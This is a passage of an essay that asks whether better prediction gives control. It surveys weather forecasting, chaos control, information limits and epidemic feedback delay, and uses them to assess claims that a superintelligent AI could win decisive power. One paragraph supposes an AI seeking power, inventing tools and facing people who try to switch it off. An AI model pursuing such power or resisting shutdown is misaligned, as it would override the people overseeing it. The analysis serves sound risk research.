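# Does better prediction give control? Evidence from weather, epidemics, economies and ecosystems, and what it implies for superintelligent AI

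## What does it mean for a better forecast to give more control?

Writers on AI risk disagree about how much a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work, could do with its intelligence alone. Some expect it to foresee and steer events well enough to win decisive power, meaning enough for one actor to get its way even if everyone else resists. Others argue that intelligence wouldn't give it that much power, because weather, epidemics, economies and ecosystems are too unpredictable and too slow to show the results of an action.

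Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, traced the first view to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future from them. They replied that in some systems small measurement errors grow so fast that no amount of intelligence can produce a long forecast, though they granted that intelligence is still useful there. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, objected on other grounds. They argued that power, "the ability to modify one's environment", is what matters, that learning to use it often requires experiments on people and organisations, and that societies will limit how fast anyone can run those experiments.

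Arguments on both sides tend to pass from prediction to power in a single move. A few definitions show how much lies in between.

### The terms

Forecast skill is how much more accurate a forecast is than a simple baseline. The World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists the usual baselines: random chance, "persistence" (tomorrow will be like today) and the long-run average. The comparison matters because accuracy alone can flatter. In a desert town where rain falls on two days in a hundred, someone who says "dry" every morning is right 98% of the time and has no skill at all. The Bureau of Meteorology's *Australian Water Information Dictionary* gives the standard formula:

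skill = (score of the forecast − score of the baseline) / (score of a perfect forecast − score of the baseline)

If the long-run average typically misses the next day's temperature by 5 degrees and the forecaster typically misses by 2, the forecaster's skill is (2 − 5) / (0 − 5), or 0.6. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one no better than the long-run average scores 0.

Control means acting on a system to move it to a chosen state or hold it there. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees controls its temperature. Someone who reads that the night will be cold and puts on a jumper makes protective use of a forecast. The jumper reduces the harm from the cold but does not control the temperature outside.

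A lever is any means of acting on a system. A radiator is a lever on a room, and vaccines, interest rates and fishery catch limits are levers on larger systems. A lever can be too weak for the job, as when a radiator can't heat a room in winter because the window is open.

Feedback delay is the time between an action and a usable measurement of its effect. If a hotel shower takes half a minute to respond to the tap, a guest who keeps turning up the heat because the water is still cold ends up scalded.

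A reactive system is one whose members change their behaviour in response to forecasts or policies. If a navigation app tells every driver that a side road is clear, the side road fills up. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it wrong. However, Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always efficiently find predictions that match what happens after people react to them, though these predictions may be nearly useless.

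Suppose a bank's depositors start a run with exactly the probability that a trusted forecaster publishes. If she publishes 50% every week, a run happens half the time. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone tell which weeks will have a run. If she publishes 0% every week, no run ever happens and she is always right. Her choice of forecast controls how likely a run is. This is why Perdomo thinks that matching outcomes is too modest a goal when forecasts influence those outcomes.

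### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) uses two decisions about rain to show when a forecast helps. Someone who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work needs to know how likely rain is, so a better forecast improves the decision. An official facing a drought, who must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, needs to know whether dancing causes rain, and no improvement in the forecast will answer that.

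In their notation, slightly simplified, a person chooses an action X, the world produces an outcome Y, and the payoff π depends on both. The effect of the action on the payoff has two parts:

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X)

The first part is the action's direct effect, which depends on the outcome, Y. An umbrella is very useful in a downpour and a nuisance in sunshine, so one has to predict Y to work out this part. The second part is how much the outcome matters multiplied by how much the action changes it, which is a causal question. This second part is zero for umbrellas because they don't change the rain, while a rain dance has no direct effect and could affect people only by changing the rain.

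Control lives in the second part. An actor who cannot change Y can prepare for it superbly and still not control it.

Kleinberg and colleagues thought that umbrella problems were common and neglected. Their main example was hip and knee replacement for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. The operation is painful and takes months to recover from, so it is wasted on someone who soon dies of something else. They used 3,305 variables from past insurance claims to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. In their simulation, operating on lower-risk patients instead of the riskiest tenth would avert 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

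Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticized the calculation in *Against Predictive Optimization*. Nearly four patients would lose their place for every futile operation avoided, and the calculation assumes that patients with the same risk of death would benefit equally from a new hip. More generally, they had found no real case in which a prediction alone was enough to pick the best intervention. Decisions about people often change the outcome being predicted. Setting a high bail because a defendant looks likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely, and charging a risky borrower a high interest rate can push them into default.

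That objection is strong when the forecast is about a person whom the decision will affect. It is much weaker for weather, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. The share of umbrella problems therefore varies considerably between fields, and so does how much a forecast can help on its own.

### From forecast to control

Turning a forecast into control requires five things: a forecast that is skilful early enough to act on, a decision that uses it, an intervention strong enough to change the system, knowledge of what the intervention does, and a measurement of the result.

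How early a forecast must come to be useful depends on how expensive it is to change plans. Millner and Heyen (2017), in *Valuing predictability*, gave the example of the head of a relief organisation who hears on Sunday that a hurricane will reach the American coast on Friday. Where it will land is very uncertain, but she will get a better forecast on Monday and a still better one on Tuesday, and can pay to move her supplies each time. In their mathematical model, the most valuable forecasts are often those only one or two steps ahead, even when changing plans is expensive. They then looked at 45 years of Atlantic hurricane forecasts. Errors had shrunk most at long range, yet for many users the smaller gains at short and medium range accounted for most of the added value. This somewhat weakens the argument from unpredictability, because an actor who can keep adjusting does not need to see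 far ahead. But the model covers only decision-makers who adapt to events, not those who try to change them.

A forecast also has to inform a decision. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy's remark that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and gives a simple rule for using them. If protection costs C and the unprotected loss would be L, protection is worthwhile when the probability of the event exceeds C/L. When protection costs a tenth of the loss, a 15% chance of disaster is enough to justify acting, and someone who waits for certainty will act too late. In real organisations, forecasts get lost well before anyone applies such a rule. *Using value chain approaches to evaluate the end-to-end warning chain* (Hoffmann, Ebert and colleagues, 2023) describes how a weather warning passes from observers to modellers to emergency services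 to the public, and says that if communication fails at any point, the best possible forecast is "essentially useless". Sometimes people receive the message and disregard it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a large trial in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool recommending the best employment programme for each jobseeker, but largely ignored it.

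Control also depends on having a way to act on the forecast. Wisconsin built a system to predict which pupils would drop out of school, and an observational study suggested that it had little or no effect on them. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The two cases differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but Georgia State's use of advisers alongside the data may help explain its better result.

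*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) gives a formula for comparing better prediction with more capacity to act. A planner can help only a fraction α of a population and chooses whom to help with a predictor that explains a fraction γ² of the variation in who benefits. In the simplest version of the model, a small increase in capacity does γ/α times as much good as an equal increase in γ. If the predictor explains a quarter of the variation (γ = 0.5) and there are tutors for 2% of pupils, the ratio is 0.5/0.02, or 25, so adding tutors is the better investment unless it costs more than 25 times as much as improving the predictor. When capacity is scarce, even a mediocre forecast is therefore usually good enough. The formula assumes that the help mostly does good and that the planner knows the costs, and the advantage of adding capacity shrinks as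 capacity grows. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) applies the same ratio to programmes that screen a population for its neediest members.

A good forecast doesn't necessarily show what an intervention will do, and it can even mislead about it. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that predicted which patients would return to hospital and found that those with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals tended to send asthma patients to intensive care, where they got better treatment. If a hospital had treated them less because of the prediction, it would have removed the cause of their good results.

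Measurement comes last and can be slow. A lender testing whether a new rule for setting loan terms reduces defaults has to wait years for borrowers to repay or default. Forecasts need checking too. In 2017, the health-software company Epic released a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. An outside evaluation in 2021 found that the tool missed 67% of sepsis patients and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

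### A dam and a better forecast

In an invented example, a dam stands above a town, and 10 of every 100 heavy storms would flood the town, at €100 million a flood. The operator can prevent a flood by emptying part of the reservoir three days ahead, which costs €20 million in lost electricity and irrigation water. Emptying is therefore worthwhile when the chance of a flood is above 20%. The operator knows only the long-run average of 10%, so she never does it, and the town loses €1,000 million per 100 storms.

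Now she gets a much better forecast. Three days ahead, it gives 10 of every 100 storms an 80% chance of causing a flood, and 8 of those 10 would cause one if she did nothing. It gives the other 90 a chance of about 2%, and 2 of them cause floods. The average squared error of the probabilities falls from 0.090 to 0.036, so skill rises from 0 to 0.60. She empties the reservoir before the 10 high-risk storms and suffers 2 floods from the others, at a total cost of €400 million. The *Warning Value Chain Glossary* defines the value of information as the value of the outcome when one acts with it, minus the value of the outcome without it. By that definition the forecast is worth €600 million, three quarters of what a perfect forecast would be worth.

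| What is missing | Cost of emptying (€m) | Flood damage (€m) | Value of the forecast (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| Lead time: the skill appears only one day ahead | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Decision: the dam's rules forbid emptying on a forecast | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Lever: the gates are too small to make enough room | 200 | 1,000 | −200 |
| Knowledge: the released water meets a swollen tributary and floods the town every time | 200 | 1,200 | −400 |

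Measurement is useful when the value is negative. An operator who watches the river below the dam will notice after a storm or two that emptying the reservoir does no good, and will stop, which brings the value back up to zero. If the operator never checks, the emptying continues and the value stays negative.

If the dam's gates don't work, or there is no dam, a better forecast gives no more control over the river. The townspeople could still evacuate when it predicts a flood, and that might be worth a great deal to them.

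### What would count as evidence

If intelligence readily turns into power, there should be fields where control rose with forecast skill while the available ways to intervene stayed much the same. Even better evidence would be a case where understanding a system well gave people a new way to intervene. Fields where skill improved a lot but control hardly did would support the sceptics, especially if the obstacle would also limit a superintelligence. Examples are a feedback delay set by biology and irreducible error, which no forecaster could remove with any obtainable information. The evidence is weaker if control hardly improved because a caseworker ignored the computer, since an AI acting on its own forecasts would have no caseworker to convince.

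Engineers can sometimes hold a system steady even though they cannot predict it for long, by measuring it often and correcting it each time. Where this works, unpredictability is less of a barrier to control than the sceptics suppose. But such cases don't support the other camp either, because the control comes from frequent correction rather than exceptional foresight.

Weather, epidemics, economies and ecosystems are sensible cases to study because people have forecast all of them for decades and have badly wanted to control them. They also differ in whether a forecast changes what happens and in how soon the results of an intervention are clear. A forecast has no effect on tomorrow's storm, but an alarming report of an epidemic can keep people at home, and traders may act on an economic forecast within seconds of its release. In a fishery, it can take years to learn whether a catch limit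 worked.

These cases are imperfect stand-ins for a contest with an AI. Some of the differences would make control easier for the AI, and others would make it harder. Central banks and fisheries agencies try to keep a whole system healthy, using the tools they already have and working within laws and budgets. An AI that wanted power might invent new tools, and might only need an edge over particular opponents, which is a smaller task than steering an economy. But it would also face opposition that a weather forecaster doesn't. People who noticed it trying to take over would hide their plans from it, change them without warning and try to switch it off.

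## Can a system be controlled when it cannot be predicted?

Controlling a system doesn't always require a long forecast. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so a detailed forecast fails after a time, and extra intelligence can postpone the failure only a little. Sceptics about superintelligent control often argue from this limit. But physicists have known since 1990 how to hold simple chaotic systems on a chosen course with small pushes, and control theorists have worked out how much information this takes and how much delay it can tolerate.

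### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Suppose a forecaster measures the state of a system with a small error ε, and the error then grows at a rate λ. After a time t it has become

error = ε × e^(λt)

The forecast remains useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error its user can tolerate. Solving for the time at which that happens gives

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε)

If Δ is the typical error of a baseline such as the long-run average, T is the predictability horizon, the lead time beyond which a detailed forecast is no better than the baseline.

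Better measurement makes ε smaller, but T grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to T. The error doubles every ln(2)/λ, or about 0.69/λ, so the improvement adds about ten doubling times, however accurate the forecast was before.

Suppose errors in a hypothetical system double every day and the user can tolerate an error of one kilometre. A forecast that starts with an error of one metre lasts ten days. Reducing the starting error to one millimetre extends the forecast to 20 days, and reducing it to a thousandth of a millimetre extends it to 30. A forecast for a whole year would need a starting error of about 10^−107 metres, which is far smaller than an atom, at about 10^−10 metres across.

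The growth rate λ matters much more than the starting error, since halving λ doubles T. But λ is a property of the system, so someone who only watches the system can't change it.

The formula also overstates how far ahead one can forecast, because it assumes a perfect model and that tiny errors grow no faster than large ones. In the atmosphere the tiniest errors grow fastest, which is why meteorologists expect a limit of roughly two weeks on detailed weather forecasts, however good the instruments are.

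### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) gives the calculation for a game simple enough to work out by hand. A ball bounces between three disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm.

Two balls travel side by side towards a disk of radius R, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at points where its surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles this difference, so the balls leave on paths that diverge by an angle of at least 2d/R. They travel at least a distance L before reaching another disk, and by then they are at least 2Ld/R apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the gap by at least 2L/R, which is 5.

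If two balls start an atom's width apart, the gap between them grows by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in 12 bounces. It is then 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit a disk dead centre while the other missed it. Nobody can predict the ball's path much further than this, because quantum mechanics makes its speed less certain the more precisely its position is known.

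The horizon formula gives the same answer. With λ = ln 5, about 1.6 per bounce, and a tolerable error of 2 cm, T is 11.9 bounces. If a machine placed the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, T would be 3.3 bounces. Improving the machine's precision a millionfold, to the size of an atom, would add fewer than nine bounces.

Heninger's description of professional pinball suggests that players can do consistently well in a game they cannot predict far ahead. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. They keep it away from the disks, where its motion is chaotic. Each catch removes the error that has built up since the last one, so the 12-bounce limit on prediction barely affects how long a good player can keep going or how many points she can score. This counts against Heninger's conclusion that a superintelligence would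 face the same low limit, and that nobody can plan a consistently good strategy for something they cannot predict.

Heninger has a point about the disks themselves. If the ball must stay among them and nobody can touch it there, the player can influence its path only at launch. But suppose the player could measure the ball after each bounce and nudge it back to within 0.1 mm of its intended path. The error would grow to about 0.5 mm by the next bounce, and the player would then correct it again. Even if errors grew tenfold per bounce instead of fivefold, they would reach only 1 mm. The player could keep the ball between the disks for as long as the corrections continued, without getting any better at predicting where an untouched ball would go.

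### Steering chaos with small pushes

A real controller may not be able to move a system directly back to where it should be. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) describes a method that requires much less power over the system. It relies on the fact that a chaotic system keeps passing close to a great many repeating cycles, though it never settles into one. The cycles are unstable, so the system soon drifts away from each one.

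The controller first records the system's behaviour, finds some of these cycles in the record and picks the one that performs best. She doesn't need the system's equations. From the same record she estimates how quickly the system drifts away from the chosen cycle, and how the cycle moves when she slightly changes a setting, such as a voltage. She then waits until the system comes close to the cycle, and changes the setting just enough that the next pass will land on a path leading back into it. She measures again on each pass and makes another small correction.

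The logistic map, a one-line equation that ecologists use as a toy model of a population, shows how small the corrections can be:

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

With r at 3.9, x jumps chaotically between 0 and 1. If x were exactly 0.7436, it would stay there forever, but near that value each step multiplies the distance from it by about −1.9. A deviation of 0.005 would grow until x was far away within about seven steps. A small increase in r raises the next x by about 0.19 times as much. The controller can therefore cancel the deviation by changing r by ten times the size of the deviation. When x is 0.005 too high, she raises r from 3.9 to 3.95, and the next x lands within 0.0003 of the target.

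The smaller the maximum push, the longer the controller must wait, on average, for the system to come close enough to its target. Random disturbances can also interrupt control. When Ott and colleagues added them to a two-variable toy model, it stayed near its target most of the time, but occasionally a large disturbance knocked it away and it wandered chaotically until it came close again. The method fails if these large disturbances are frequent.

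Ott and colleagues nevertheless argued that "the presence of chaos can be a great advantage". A small push barely changes a system in a stable routine, but a chaotic system has many different cycles, and a controller can switch it between them with small pushes. Within a year, experimenters had used the method to switch a physical system between two cycles at will. However, small pushes can only hold a system in behaviour that it already comes close to on its own.

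### Holding a butterfly on one wing

Edward Lorenz's 1963 model, a set of three equations often called Lorenz-63, is the classic example of chaos in weather research. Its state traces a butterfly shape, circling one wing and crossing to the other at irregular intervals. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tried to keep the state on one wing.

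One run of the model stood in for nature. The controller did not have its true state, only noisy measurements taken every eight time steps. After each measurement, the controller ran three slightly different forecasts. If any of them crossed to the other wing, it gave the nature run a tiny push at every step until the next measurement. It chose the direction of the push by comparing a forecast that crossed with one that didn't.

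With forecasts about four orbits long and pushes of size 0.05, the controller kept the system on one wing for all 8,000 steps in 39 of 40 runs. That is about 107 orbits, more than 25 times the length of the forecasts. Pushing only one of the three variables could also work, with pushes about 3% as large as the typical measurement error.

The controller still needed forecasts that reached some way ahead. It nearly always failed when they covered less than about two and a half orbits, perhaps because the model takes about 2.3 orbits on average to change wings. Random pushes didn't work, and even with pushes ten times as large, only 21 of the 40 runs succeeded.

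In *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems*, Sawada (2024) got better results on the same task by making fuller use of the three forecasts. His controller succeeded through all 16,000 rounds of measurement. It could also work with much shorter forecasts, but then it needed larger pushes, because small ones had less time to grow. Larger pushes can therefore make up for some lack of foresight, provided they are in the right direction. With long forecasts, the pushes at one setting drove the model off the butterfly.

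Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, used a larger toy model, which they could observe only partly and with errors. Small pushes again worked, this time to prevent extreme events.

The Lorenz-63 controllers had advantages that nobody has with real weather. Their forecasts used the same equations as the "nature" they were controlling, and they could change its three variables directly. The atmosphere has vastly more variables, and there is no machine for adjusting them. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) makes the same criticism of earlier work on toy models, then tries Sawada's method on a simulated cyclone.

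### How much information control takes

Both prediction and control use up information, and comparing how they use it explains why one can outlast the other. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), measured a controller's success by how much it reduces uncertainty about the state of a system. One bit of information is enough to halve the number of equally likely possibilities. They proved that

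reduction with feedback ≤ best reduction when acting blind + bits of information gathered

Suppose a lamp in another room is equally likely to be on or off, and the only button toggles it. Pressing the button without looking leaves the lamp equally likely to be on or off. A controller who looks first gains one bit of information and can then make sure the lamp is off. If the room also has an "off" button, she can press it without looking. An action that forces many different states into one can therefore save the controller a lot of measuring. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* gives the example of a hand brake, which works the same way whatever the car is doing.

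When a controller steers a chaotic system with small pushes, her uncertainty about its state tends to grow whichever push she chooses, so she has to keep gathering information to hold that uncertainty steady. If the uncertainty doubles at every step and she wants to keep the state within a certain band, she must find out at every step which half of the band it is in.

The data-rate theorem turns this into a required speed. Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, explain it as a race. Between one message from the sensor and the next, the controller's error grows by some factor, a. A message of R bits can shrink the error by a factor of at most 2^R. If 2^R is smaller than a, the error grows without limit, so control requires

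R > log₂(a)

In Heninger's pinball game, errors grow fivefold with each bounce, so predicting each additional bounce takes about 2.3 more bits of information (log₂ 5). Someone forecasting 12 bounces from the launch needs about 28 bits (12 × 2.3) at the start, which means knowing the ball's position to about one part in 244 million. This is close to the physical limit on precision. A player who can nudge the ball also needs about 2.3 bits per bounce, but she collects them during the game, so she needs only a few at a time and can continue indefinitely.

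The original theorem assumed perfect measurements and a limited link between the sensor and the controller. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for the measurements themselves. If several independent errors grow in a system, the controller must receive information at least as fast as those errors together generate uncertainty. No method of analysing the measurements can overcome this limit, so a superintelligence with poor sensors would face it too. Meeting the minimum isn't always enough, because some kinds of uncertainty take extra information to resolve.

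These results are cleanest for linear systems, in which doubling a disturbance doubles its effect. For nonlinear systems, the same formula gives the information needed to hold the system near a balance point. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) stresses that different mathematics is needed for keeping such a system within a wider region or bringing it back from any state.

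The minimum amount of information a controller needs can be small. A system with a thousand independent errors, each doubling daily, generates 1,000 bits of uncertainty a day, which is less than a full text message holds. Intelligence would help find the right thousand bits among billions of measurements, which may be very hard. But the controller must also be able to act on every one of the thousand errors, and more data cannot provide that ability.

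### When the correction comes late

Delay can defeat a controller who has plenty of information. A simple model of the problem is

dx/dt = ax − kx(t − τ)

Here x is the system's distance from its target, a is the rate at which that distance grows without correction, and k is the strength of the correction. The correction is proportional to what the distance was a time τ earlier. With no delay, any k larger than a will bring the system back to its target.

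With a delay, a weak correction barely keeps up with the growth, and a strong one overshoots, because it goes on pushing against an error that has already disappeared. This is how the hotel guest with the slow shower gets scalded. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, showed that a correction of strength k works only if the delay is shorter than

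arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

This is always less than 1/a. Once aτ reaches 1, no choice of k will stabilise the system.

If errors double every three days, a is about 0.23 per day and 1/a is about 4.3 days. Stronger corrections act faster but tolerate less delay:

| Strength of correction (k/a) | Time to halve an error if there were no delay | Longest delay the correction can survive |
|---|---|---|
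| 1.1 | 30 days | 4.1 days |
| 2 | 3 days | 2.6 days |
| 5 | 18 hours | 1.2 days |

Now suppose the delay is ten days. Then aτ is about 2.3, well over the limit, and simple proportional feedback is hopeless.

A controller can use a model to compensate for the delay. She uses it to calculate where the system will be when her next correction takes effect, based on the ten-day-old measurement and the corrections already on their way. With a perfect model, the limit on aτ disappears. Kunisch and Rodrigues use a forecast of this kind. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, did something similar for chaotic systems that move too fast for the Ott-Grebogi-Yorke method, by calculating each push one or more cycles ahead.

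Better forecasting therefore gives more control here, which is a point in favour of those who expect a lot from superintelligence. But a forecast can't include a disturbance that nobody could have known about, and such a disturbance grows by a factor of e^(aτ) before any correction can reach it. In the example, this factor is e^2.3, or about 10. If travellers bring 100 unexpected infections into a country where cases double every three days, there will be about 1,000 before a response with a ten-day delay has any effect.

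The effect of an error in the model also grows during the delay. If cases actually double every two and a half days, they will grow 16-fold in ten days, but the controller will have prepared for only tenfold growth. A superintelligence might estimate the doubling time better, but it would still face the tenfold growth unless it could slow the spread or shorten the delay. Cutting the delay to five days would reduce the growth to about threefold.

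Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, applied this kind of analysis to the first months of the pandemic. One strategy he examined was mitigation, in which a government tries to guide the epidemic along a planned course by tightening and loosening restrictions. He found this infeasible if each infected person infects substantially more than one other, because the epidemic grows too much before officials can see the results of their last decision. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) similarly finds that limits on movement fail to keep an epidemic stable if the delay is too long compared with how long people are infectious.

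Casella's other strategy was suppression, in which a government imposes restrictions strict enough to make infections fall and keeps them in place. This can work despite the delay because it doesn't depend on fine adjustments. But reported new cases keep rising throughout the delay, and the number of people known to be ill peaks even later. In Casella's model, that peak was eight times the level on the day of the decision in Italy and ten times in France, so a government that waits until its hospitals are half full acts far too late.

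### When long forecasts are worth less

Someone who can keep correcting course has less use for long-range forecasts. Millner and Heyen made the general case for this in 2021, using a model of a decision-maker who follows a moving target and loses out both when she is off target and when she changes position. In their model, short-range forecasts can matter much more to her than long-range ones, even if she cares a lot about the future and the distant future is very uncertain.

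A stripped-down version shows how this works. In each period she pays the square of her distance from the target, plus c times the square of her latest move. Her best position is a weighted average of where she was before, where the target is now and where she expects it to be in each later period. If she cares equally about all periods, each extra period of lead time multiplies the weight on a forecast by

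w = (1 + 2c − √(1 + 4c)) / (2c)

When moving is easy (c = 0.1), w is only 0.08, and she can nearly ignore everything beyond the next period. At c = 1, w is 0.38. Even at c = 10, w is 0.73, so she gives a forecast ten periods ahead about 4% of the weight she gives the target's present position.

The result depends on being able to change course, so a long forecast is most valuable to someone who can act only once or only slowly. A city that has one chance to choose the height of a sea wall needs a forecast for as long as the wall will stand. A forecast must also extend at least to when an action takes effect. If an action takes ten days to work, tomorrow's forecast doesn't help, however accurate it is.

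### Learning what a lever does

In the toy models, the effects of a push were either known or could be learned by watching a system that repeated itself quickly. In real systems, people often don't know what an intervention will do, and finding out can take far longer than carrying it out.

Suppose someone has a treatment that might reduce the rain from a storm by 10%. Storms vary a great deal anyway, and the standard deviation of their rainfall, a measure of its typical spread, is as large as the average. The researchers treat some storms, chosen at random, and leave others alone. The usual formula for the number of storms they need in each group is

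n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread / effect)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The spread is ten times the effect, so n is 2 × 7.85 × 100, or about 1,570 storms per group and 3,140 in total. If a region gets 30 suitable storms a year, the trial will take roughly a century.

The effects of powerful interventions are much easier to detect. Testing a treatment that cut rainfall by half would take only about 63 storms per group, or a little more than four years, while testing one that cut it by 5% would take about 400 years. Researchers can save time by running the trial in several regions at once, if the treatment works the same way in all of them.

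Better forecasts can also shorten the trial. If the researchers can predict how much rain each storm would have produced without treatment, they can compare the actual rain with the prediction, which removes much of the natural variation from the comparison. A forecast that accounts for three quarters of the variation cuts the trial from about 105 years to 26, and one that accounts for nine tenths cuts it to about ten. How much further the trial can be shortened depends on how much of the remaining variation is unpredictable.

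The time between cases matters most. A physicist testing a 10% effect on an equally noisy laser also needs about 3,140 trials, but a laser that fires a thousand times a second can complete them in just over three seconds.

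## What have better weather forecasts achieved?

Weather forecasters have made predictions every day for decades and found out within days whether they were right. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, call this a fundamental advantage over many other sciences. Since the 1980s, forecasts for three to ten days ahead have gained about one day of range per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. According to The Irish Times' *Talking about the weather*, a one-week forecast is now about as good as a three-day forecast was in 1980.

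### How forecasts improved

Around 1900, Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed that forecasters measure the state of the atmosphere and use the laws of motion and heat to calculate how it will change. A group in Stockholm made the first real-time computer forecasts in 1954, but computers weren't powerful enough to solve the full equations until the 1970s. By 2015, forecasting centres were solving them at about half a billion points at each time step.

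Much of the improvement came from better estimates of the atmosphere's starting state. Forecasters have to find a state of the whole atmosphere that fits scattered readings from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. In 1997 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) adopted a method that adjusts the starting state until a short forecast matches the readings taken over several hours. The method made satellite data far more useful, and forecasts for the southern hemisphere became almost as good as those for the northern.

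A poor six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014 shows how much the starting state matters. Bauer and colleagues traced the error to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they reran the forecast and forced that region to follow the real weather, about half of the error over Europe disappeared.

Centres also began running many forecasts at once from slightly different starting states. If the forecasts stay close together, users can be fairly confident in them.

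Hurricane forecasts have improved especially fast. In the US National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found that errors in a storm's predicted position one to three days ahead had fallen by about 75% over two decades. In 2025 the average five-day error in the Atlantic was 162 nautical miles (300 km). They also compared the official forecasts with a simple model that uses a storm's current motion and how past storms moved, but no information about the surrounding atmosphere. Two days ahead, the official errors were 72% smaller than the model's.

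### What AI models have added

Developers train an AI weather model on decades of past weather. The model takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state a few hours later, without solving the equations of physics. Forecasters feed each prediction back into the model to go further ahead, but they still need a good starting state.

ECMWF began issuing AI forecasts in February 2025. They were better in most respects than the forecasts from its physics model, which had just had its largest improvement in over a decade. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report errors typically 5–15% smaller in the medium range. For rain and snow, the AI forecasts added half a day to a day of lead time. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, introduced its own AI models in December 2025, including one that Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) made by fine-tuning a Google model.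 Early results in insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) show that NOAA's set of AI forecasts stayed skilful 18 to 24 hours longer than the older physics-based set, a gain that would have taken most of a decade at the historical pace. Combining the AI and physics forecasts gave better results than using either alone.

For hurricanes, the best AI forecasts come from Google DeepMind. In the Atlantic in 2025, their position errors were slightly smaller than those of the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts up to three days ahead. The lead then grew. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, in results up to early September 2026, DeepMind's five-day position errors in the Atlantic and Pacific were as much as 30% smaller than the Hurricane Center's.

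Hurricane Isaias hit Destin, Florida, in October 2026. The traditional European and American models put the landfall too far west and at least a day too late (Lowry 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*). DeepMind's forecast three days ahead got the time of landfall right to within a few hours.

AI forecasts of a storm's strength are less impressive. The Hurricane Center's director told Meszaros (2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*) that DeepMind's were no better than the official ones over the 2026 season to early September, and were worse for Isaias. ECMWF's AI model had underestimated storms' strength so badly that its forecasts were worse than the baseline. Its developers have since found a correction that cut those errors to a third of their previous size in tests on 2025 storms.

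A slightly less accurate forecast can be easier to use if it changes less between runs. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest errors overall but shifted back and forth from one run to the next, while the official forecast moved steadily east. The Hurricane Center accepts slightly larger errors to keep its forecasts steady, because changing an evacuation plan every six hours is expensive and confusing.

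### Why Lorenz expected a limit

In a simple chaotic system, better measurement can always extend a forecast a little. But in 1969 Edward Lorenz argued that there is a limit to how far ahead the atmosphere can be forecast, however precise the measurements.

His argument depends on the fact that air moves in eddies of many sizes, and that small ones usually change faster than large ones. A thundercloud can grow in an hour, while a storm system 1,000 km across lasts for days. An error in the small eddies soon spoils the forecast of eddies twice as large, and so on up to the storm system. The time an error takes to spread from eddies of size L to the next size up is roughly proportional to

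L^((3 − p)/2)

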